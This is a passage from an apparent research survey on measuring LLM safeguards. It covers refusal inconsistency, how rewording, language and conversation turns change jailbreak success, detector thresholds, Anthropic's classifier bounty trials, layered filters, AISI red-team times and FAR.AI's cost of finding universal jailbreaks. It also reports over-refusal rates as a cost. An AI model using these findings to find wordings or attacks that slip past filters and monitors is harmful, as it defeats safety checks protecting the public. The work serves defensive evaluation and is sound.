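Larsen also looked at how many samples a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, one answer matched the majority decision of five answers 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 94.8% of the time. However, the majority decision is a poor measure of what an attacker can get, because a prompt that gets through once in 20 tries still counts as refused.

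A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. The hardware processes requests in batches, and a different batch can change the rounding enough to alter a word. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of answers were identical across repeated runs at this setting. The grader's verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the averages barely moved. Graders also sometimes label identical answers differently. Larsen's grader did this for 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 had produced five identical answers.

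Commercial assistants also sometimes refuse and sometimes answer the same request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took benign and controversial prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times. The share that got both refusals and answers across those four repeats was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are too uncertain to rank the models, because GPT-5.6 sol's share could be from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how Jordan handled responses on which the two judges disagreed. The count also leaves out prompts that a model refused the first time and then answered all four times, which are inconsistent too.

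### Changing the words

*PsychoSafe* (2026) describes an early test of rewording, SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe instructions and 19 ways of rephrasing them. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues asked how much a test misses by using only one wording. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave the same texts to five models, all now superseded, at temperature 0.

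The first three columns of figures show the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The last column shows the share of 250 legitimate prompts that the model answered in the original wording but refused when reworded in at least one way.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Any of the five | New false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
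| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No rewording got harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, on average, than the original wording. But different requests succeeded in different wordings, so the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer nearly doubled when all wordings were counted. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly. Only one rewording raised any model's rate of harmful answers by a statistically significant amount, and most of the other significant changes lowered it. A tester who looked only for the most dangerous wording would therefore have missed many of the requests that got harmful answers.

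To check whether chance was responsible, Zhou and colleagues sent the requests in their original wording five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from a safe answer to an unsafe one. On average, a single wording revealed 53% of the failures found by all five wordings together, and three wordings revealed 85%. These percentages apply only to these five wordings, since a sixth could reveal more failures.

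Attack settings have a similar effect. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to papers that report an attack's success under one chosen setting. They propose reporting union coverage, which is the worst-of-k result over all the settings tested, and a variant sensitivity measure:

(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

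Sensitivity is 0 when every setting works equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. One attack, which writes requests in a code, was tested with 36 settings on 100 requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, and at least one setting succeeded on 43%. Against Mistral 7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% and the mean was 15.9%, so the sensitivity was 0.80. Every request succeeded with at least one setting. In a second attack, another model rewrites the request over several rounds. Its best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of three templates succeeded on 88%. As with Huang's settings, some of these gaps may come from having more tries.

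Small changes in layout can also trigger a deployed assistant's safeguards. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 received the same forty harmless digits in two layouts. It refused none of the requests with the digits written compactly but 44% of those with spaces between the digits, and the refusals carried a cybersecurity label. A separate classifier can be just as sensitive to phrasing. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), Llama Guard 3 gave one polite refusal an average safety score of 0.98 out of 1. For at least one prompt, however, its scores for that refusal and another with the same meaning differed by 0.96.

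### Changing the language, the conversation or the system prompt

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares refusals of harmful prompts in 23 languages. On average, several families of open models refused 87.9% of the prompts in languages with plenty of training data, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful prompts, whichever parts of them were translated.

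Translation can even increase refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that two small models refused disguised harmful requests more often in Bengali than in English, by 27.8 and 41.1 percentage points. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful in languages other than English, probably because they followed long role-play instructions less well. Averaging the results for plain and disguised requests would hide that translation affects them in opposite ways. Refusals of harmless requests also vary by language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), one version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

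A request may also get a different decision later in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) uses a simulated user who keeps pressing for harmful help. The share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The user's later messages differ from the first, so the fall doesn't show that length alone weakens a refusal.

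Earlier turns can also make a model more cautious. Jordan asked nine commercial models for negative opinions about types of institution, such as which one least deserved its reputation. The models answered these questions less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, when they had first answered a neutral question on the same topic. The answer rate didn't drop for prompts from public benchmarks, so a tester can't assume a harmless opening always has the same effect.

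For system prompts, it helps to separate how well a model tells harmful requests from legitimate ones and how willing it is to refuse at all. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(b) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(b) + z(f)]

Here b is the share of harmful requests refused, f is the share of legitimate requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the assistant better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. Across 13 models, c was 0.302 with system prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering directly. With d′ at 2.4, close to the average, switching from prompts that stress answering to prompts that stress refusing raises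 refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of legitimate ones from 4% to 7%.

The prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. They mostly moved models along the same ROC curve, as changing a classifier's threshold does. The evidence is more limited for current assistants, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

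The product around a model can affect refusals even more. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score a pseudo-scientific text in all 15 runs on the web but never refused through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 identical runs at temperature 0 and in 3 of 20 in a later round.

### Whether the reworded request still means the same

If a system changes its decision when a request is reworded, that is a mistake only if the meaning stayed the same. Suppose a system refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. A tester rewords 100 harmful requests, and 18 of the new versions turn out to be harmless. The system correctly answers those 18, so the tester reports a flip rate of 18% even though the system made no errors. If the tester counts harmful answers instead of refusals, accidentally harmless versions make rewording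 look less dangerous than it is, because a harmless request can't produce a harmful answer.

The figure of 18 is realistic. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether each rewording kept the harmful intent. Between 92% and 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions passed, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. Dropping the versions that failed lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst-of-five result from 27.8% to 25.9%, so most of the effect did not come from rewordings that changed the intent. But the same model also judged whether answers were harmful, and its mistakes on the two tasks may be related.

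Worst-of-k results are especially sensitive to paraphrases that change a request's meaning. If each of four paraphrases has an independent 10% chance of doing so, 34% of requests will have at least one faulty paraphrase.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of models' decisions rather than their refusals, describes a more careful check. A model rewrote 285 prompts, and each rewrite was judged separately on four requirements: it had to keep the same meaning, keep the same constraints, read as natural English and change the wording substantially. 262 rewrites passed, and the researchers read 50 of them and found no change in meaning. The last requirement matters because near-copies would make any system look consistent.

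Automatic scores take less effort but are less reliable. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) made five variants of each of 2,000 legitimate requests. A variant had to score at least 0.60 for similarity of meaning, share no more than 90% of its characters with the original on a standard overlap measure, and get a middling score from three safety classifiers. A question about picking a lock and one about stopping a burglar from picking it could both pass such a test, though they ask for different things.

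### Applying the same tests to legitimate requests

A system that refuses everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency on harmful requests is worth little unless the system also answers legitimate requests consistently. In Zhou and colleagues' study, rewording caused new false refusals on 6% to 18% of legitimate prompts and new harmful answers on 5% to 13% of harmful ones. The two sets of prompts covered different subjects, so the figures don't show which problem is larger.

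Two systems can refuse legitimate requests equally often but differ in how consistently they do so. Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts in their test. They then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, using a score based on word meanings and the model's predictions. The score exceeded their threshold for 41% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's. However, the score doesn't directly count contradictory decisions, and the test identified refusals only by looking for refusal phrases.

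Sometimes people disagree about whether two legitimate requests are equivalent. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), a model never refused when users asked for a list of local providers, but it refused 64% to 84% of the time when they asked for advice about doctors or nursing homes, or asked whom to trust. A user may see these as the same question, but a developer could reasonably argue that recommending a doctor calls for more caution than listing several.

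Testers can separate the effect of content from that of phrasing by rewording only the part of a request that seems to cause the refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) does this for small models that refuse more often when the user claims a legal role. Rewording a claim to be a lawyer barely changed Llama's refusals, which went from 11 to 12 in 200, but raised those of another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57. The claim itself seems to raise refusals in both models, but the size of the effect in Apertus also depends on the phrasing.

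The worst-of-k result means something different for legitimate users than for attackers. Suppose a tester writes 100 legitimate requests in five wordings each, and the system refuses 20 of the requests in exactly one wording and two in all five. The average refusal rate is 6%, the worst-of-five result is 22%, and 2% of requests fail in every wording. If all the wordings are equally common, a user who gives up after one refusal faces the 6% rate. A user willing to try all five would go without an answer on only 2% of requests, but would lose time whenever another request was refused at first.

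## Experiments that vary the strictness of a filter

Testing a finished assistant gives one block rate and one false refusal rate, but it doesn't show whether the developer could have achieved a better combination. To find out, researchers have to change the filter and measure both rates again. Changing only the threshold moves the system along its ROC curve. A better filter has a different curve and can block more attacks at the same false refusal rate.

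If a new filter blocks 95% of attacks and the old one blocked 85%, the new one may be running at a stricter threshold rather than better distinguishing attacks from legitimate requests. A fair comparison first sets both filters to the same false-positive rate. This is hard because the rate depends on which legitimate requests the developer uses to set it.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal computations to identify jailbreaks. MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect checks for internal signals related to refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They ran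 all four on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. For comparison, they also tested a filter that uses only the text and flags improbable strings of words.

Each threshold was set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts that real users had typed, the detector MTK flagged 11.6% with Llama 3 and 27.2% with Mistral, with the other two models in between. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

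MTK's Dolly threshold came out too low because the curated instructions scored lower than the prompts people actually type. The small size of the calibration sample doesn't explain the problem. When the researchers set the threshold on an equally small sample of real prompts, MTK flagged fewer legitimate requests. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts fixed most of the problem, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table shows both settings for Llama 2, with block rates averaged over the twelve families.

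| Detector | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Real prompts flagged | Attacks caught, real-user threshold | Real prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 23.6% | 57.0% | 5.4% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 4.0% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 7.8% | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 7.8% | 48.8% | 4.4% |

MTK ranks third of the four detectors when each flags about 5% of legitimate prompts. It looks like the best with the curated threshold, but much of that lead comes from flagging nearly a quarter of legitimate prompts.

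A 5% false-positive rate is still far too high for a popular assistant. At a target of 1%, the best internal detector was the linear probe on Llama 3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on the same model caught only 17.4%, even though it had the largest area under the ROC curve in the study (0.962, compared with 0.938 for the linear probe).

All of these block rates are probably too high. The attackers in this study submitted known jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors, and the models are old and small. The study also counts flagged attack prompts rather than prevented harmful answers, so the block rates include attacks that would have failed anyway.

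### Catching one attack and missing another

When a detector misses some kind of attack, a developer will naturally add examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a reference set of 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling a family of attacks that MTK usually missed, then reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at about 5%.

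On Llama 3, detection of the targeted family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, detection of the targeted family rose from 1.1% to 100%, while the average for the others fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, both rates fell, from 43.8% to 32.4% for the targeted family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts did not improve detection of the targeted family on any model, so the type of example mattered.

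The targeted examples raised average detection across all twelve families by one to three percentage points on three of the models, but cut it from about 47% to 11% on Mistral. Even the small gains may not help much, because an attacker can switch to whichever family the detector now catches less often. A developer who patches a filter after an incident therefore needs to rerun the old attacks as well as the new one.

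Drawing a different random reference set also changed Mistral's detection of this family from 0% to 100%, even with the same test prompts. A single published result for such a detector may therefore depend heavily on which examples its developers happened to draw.

### Anthropic's classifiers, from prototype to public trial

Anthropic's work shows how far a developer with more data and larger models can move both rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. A language model generated training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The examples were then translated, paraphrased and disguised in the style of jailbreaks.

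The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, too much for Anthropic to have sold it. In a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 per report, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six.

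A filter that refuses nearly half of all requests should be hard to beat, so this result alone is weak evidence about a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a better version for the same kinds of weapon, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on claude.ai traffic. On a sample of attacks from the bounty programme, the prototype let through 0.5% and the new version let through fewer. However, nobody in the programme had attacked the new version directly, and people who could see its refusals might have found other ways past it.

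A third version covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement (2025), 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The researchers had discarded attacks that failed even on a model with no safety training, which helps explain the 86% rate. Sharma and colleagues found that 117 replies, equal to about 1.2% of the attacks, already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

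The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000 conversations from claude.ai, an increase that was not statistically significant. The extra refusals were much more common on chemistry questions. In a sample of 1,000 real chemistry questions, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on easier exam questions.

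In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Over roughly 3,700 hours, 339 people got past at least one of the eight test questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Another came close to finding one.

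The trial made attacks easier in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the trial corrected the impression left by the bounty programme, because about the same amount of effort, from different people against a different system, was enough to find a universal jailbreak.

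### What the successor improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems, starting with their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that draw out answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, judged by the same standard as in the first bounty programme. The exchange classifier in the second row scores each answer together with its request.

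| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

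The fall in refusals looks larger in Anthropic's public summary than in the table. The summary reports an 87% drop by comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But the 2025 figure is an increase measured in a small sample of conversations, while the final system's figure is the share of all queries that were flagged. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

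The refusal figures in the table come from each system's first week on production traffic. The researchers report the same 0.05% for the final system from a month of shadow deployment, in which a developer runs a classifier on live traffic and records its outputs without acting on them. Both measurements are much better evidence about ordinary users than the prototype's bounty programme or the sample of 5,000 conversations.

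The security figures are less certain because they rest on so few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The evidence for the newer approach as a whole is stronger. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the old design, though the bounty rules, test questions and guarded models also changed between systems.

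No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because participants also missed the ones that experts found in the two-stage system.

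### Computing cost as a third side of the trade-off

A filter also uses computing time, and a developer can often improve the other two measures by using more of it. The chemical weapons classifiers of 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The exchange classifier stopped attacks better and refused less often, but cost 50% more than the rebuilt 2025 design. A developer with millions of users might reject it on price alone.

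The two-stage cascade makes good filtering cheaper, because the large classifier checks only what a small one flags. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share e of traffic goes on to the second check, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, so checking everything with the large classifier would take more than twice as much. The table shows a larger total saving, a factor of 5.4, because the researchers also switched to a more efficient large classifier.

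The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the assistant has already computed. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The cascade also eases the trade-off between blocking and false refusals. A flag at the first check only sends the request to the larger classifier, so the developer can set the first threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack and rely on the larger classifier to clear the legitimate requests. The developer can spend the money saved on a better second classifier. But that classifier can't catch attacks that the first check fails to flag.

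The developer also has to choose which exchanges get a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's assistant, describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model decides those in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more exchanges to the language model and raises the cost.

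A second check does not guarantee a better result. *CT0* (2026) tested a fast detector on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written in a similar style. At one threshold, the detector caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. A cascade that sent about a third of requests to a language model caught 94.4% and flagged 14.8%. This result lies almost exactly on a straight line between the results for the two thresholds, so the developer could have done about as well without the language model by picking one of the two thresholds at random for each request.

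### Safeguards stacked on top of each other

Developers often layer safeguards because they expect one to catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna 7B. The seven were a guard model (a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters), two probes, two text filters, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that tries several altered copies of a request and follows the majority outcome.

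An automated attacker worked on 100 harmful requests and adapted its prompts to each safeguard. With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model cut the success rate to 3% and the voting method cut it to 65%. With the other five safeguards, the rate was between 72% and 75%, not detectably different from using no safeguard.

#### Whether the layers fail on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then put the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. Four of the seven each let at least 770 through and returned the model's own answer. These four fail on the same prompts only because they rarely intervene. Their thresholds allowed them to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting they classified most attacks as ordinary.

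When the attacker could rewrite the prompt for each safeguard, many of the same harmful requests got through different safeguards. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, successes had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that exactly the same requests got through both. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a similar correlation, 0.62, so the overlap does not by itself show that the safeguards share a weakness. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and accounting for that removed 71% of the correlation.

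A developer needs to know how well the complete stack performs, but measuring the layers one at a time overestimated its protection. Without the guard model, the separate results suggested that 47.3% of attacks would get past all six remaining layers. When the attacker targeted the six together, 57.3% got through, compared with 64.7% for the best single layer.

The full stack of seven layers let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance. False refusals rose much more. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, 26% went unanswered with the guard model alone and 83% with the full stack. Counting the prompts that at least one layer refused on its own would have predicted 60%. The layers interacted, so 23 of the harmless prompts went unanswered even though no single layer had refused them. Ordinary users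 would see far fewer refusals, since these prompts were chosen to be difficult, but six extra layers are clearly not worth adding if they triple refusals and add no measurable protection.

#### Why a high block rate may prevent little

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily. One probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%) but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. A text filter that blocked only 295 prompts changed the outcome more, since many of those attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

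Block rates also depend on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a second attack on Vicuna, in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its request. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard model, so the guard model had little visible effect, although it had seemed to stop almost every attempt in the first test.

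#### When the grader refuses to grade

Attack success was graded by a language model with safety training, which declined to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers. Most of these answers came from successful attacks, presumably because their content was harmful enough to trigger a refusal. Counting such answers as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for the unprotected model and for every safeguard except the guard model, which had no such cases in the main test.

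Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 240 answers to a second grader from another company, which judged 167 of them harmful. Leaving those 167 out of the successes would have lowered the baseline success rate from 74% to 66% and made the guard model look less useful than it was. Anthropic's grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions in its public trial. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

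### Which changes moved the curve

Improvements are clearest in experiments that held the false-positive rate fixed. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same false-positive rate, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, or were trained on examples of harmless topics, including chemistry unrelated to weapons. Leaving out the harmless examples lowered detection by more than 40 percentage points in one comparison. These examples helped the filter block more attacks because the developer could lower its threshold without refusing as many legitimate requests.

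Cunningham and colleagues also improved results by averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier. When each system was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, the combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, as people hope when they stack safeguards. Any one of the stacked safeguards could block a request, so their false refusals accumulated. With an average, a strong "harmless" score from one part can outweigh a weak "harmful" score from the other.

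The exchange classifier probably shifted the tradeoff curve too, since serious vulnerabilities and production refusals both fell by about half. The last step, from the two-stage cascade to the final system, is harder to classify because vulnerabilities fell and refusals rose, as they would under a stricter threshold. The drop in vulnerabilities is also based on a single discovery. The eightfold cut in compute is the only certain improvement from this step.

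Recalibrating the detectors on real prompts changed how many attacks they caught and how many legitimate requests they blocked, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. It was still useful, because a developer who believes the false-positive rate is 5% when it is actually 27% can't choose a sensible threshold.

Anthropic's low refusal rates also come from filters with a narrow target. Few people on claude.ai ask about anything close to chemical or nuclear weapons, so a filter for those subjects can be strict and still refuse only one query in 2,000. Security work is a harder case because many of its requests are dual-use, and none of these experiments measured the curve for a cybersecurity filter on real traffic.

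## Red-team tests that count hours and money

A fixed list of prompts is a poor measure of how hard a system is to break once the system stops nearly all of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four leading assistants, done for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers sent each assistant 360 undisguised harmful requests, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 gave no harmful answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15 requests. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on this test, but when the researchers searched at random for universal jailbreaks, they found 18 for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

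Attackers also search for ways through, so testers of strong systems now measure how much work a capable person needs to find one, in hours, dollars or prompts sent. These measures can distinguish a system that takes seven hours to break from one that takes seventy, even if both refuse every request on a fixed list. However, the result depends on the person searching as well as the system.

### Hours of expert work

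The main figures in hours come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known attack. Getting past the second system's safeguards required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort.

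This comparison rests on only two systems, although Computer Weekly reported it as an increase across multiple model generations. AISI names neither system and doesn't say whether the same company made both. That matters because recent models from different companies took AISI's red team anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours, as Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there. If the two systems came from companies that far apart, progress would account for only the remaining fourfold difference.

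The gap within a single model can be almost as large. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI explains that some safeguards cover only certain subjects, and that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier for developers to block. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

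Luck also affects these times. Suppose a tester has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1 / (1 + r). The table applies this formula to AISI's comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
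| Two systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 | 2.4% |
| One model, two kinds of harm | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 3.2% |
| Recent models, two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 9.1% |

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 40-fold difference, but it could more plausibly explain the difference between companies. The real chances of getting such differences by luck are somewhat higher, because AISI chose which comparisons to present and probably chose striking ones. Davies himself calls hours a "pretty rough metric".

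AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested and little sign that more capable models are harder to attack. In a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training.

### Newer results from the same testers

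In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team, led by the computer scientist Davies, had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI has about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

This was probably the test of GPT-5.5 covered in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

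Results were similar for the next model, GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results concern hacking rather than biology, so they don't extend the earlier comparison, and six hours in 2026 is not a decline from seven hours in 2025. The posts AISI's red team had listed by 23 November 2026 include no newer series of times, so the 40-fold figure remains a single comparison between two systems.

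### The price of a random search

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues built software that assembles jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

The 360 harmful goals are divided equally among five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half are plainly harmful aims. Timm and colleagues first tested each candidate jailbreak on eight goals in each domain. If it worked on at least half of the eight in a domain, they tested it on 24 others in that domain, and if it worked on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it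 worked on at least 75% of the full set (54 goals) in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spend per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Most of the difference between $58 and $278 therefore comes from how many jailbreaks each search found.

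The expert's choices made a much larger difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the same experience would need far fewer candidates than the random search, but neither price includes the expert's wages or the cost of building the software.

### What one attacker would pay

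An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are really a single weakness. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. With the symbols simplified, the formula is

cost = c × n × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, n is the average number of requests used for each candidate, and V is the number of candidates. W is the sum of every candidate's chance of passing the attacker's tests, so V / W is roughly the number of candidates the attacker tries before one passes. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates are all different and rises as they become more alike.

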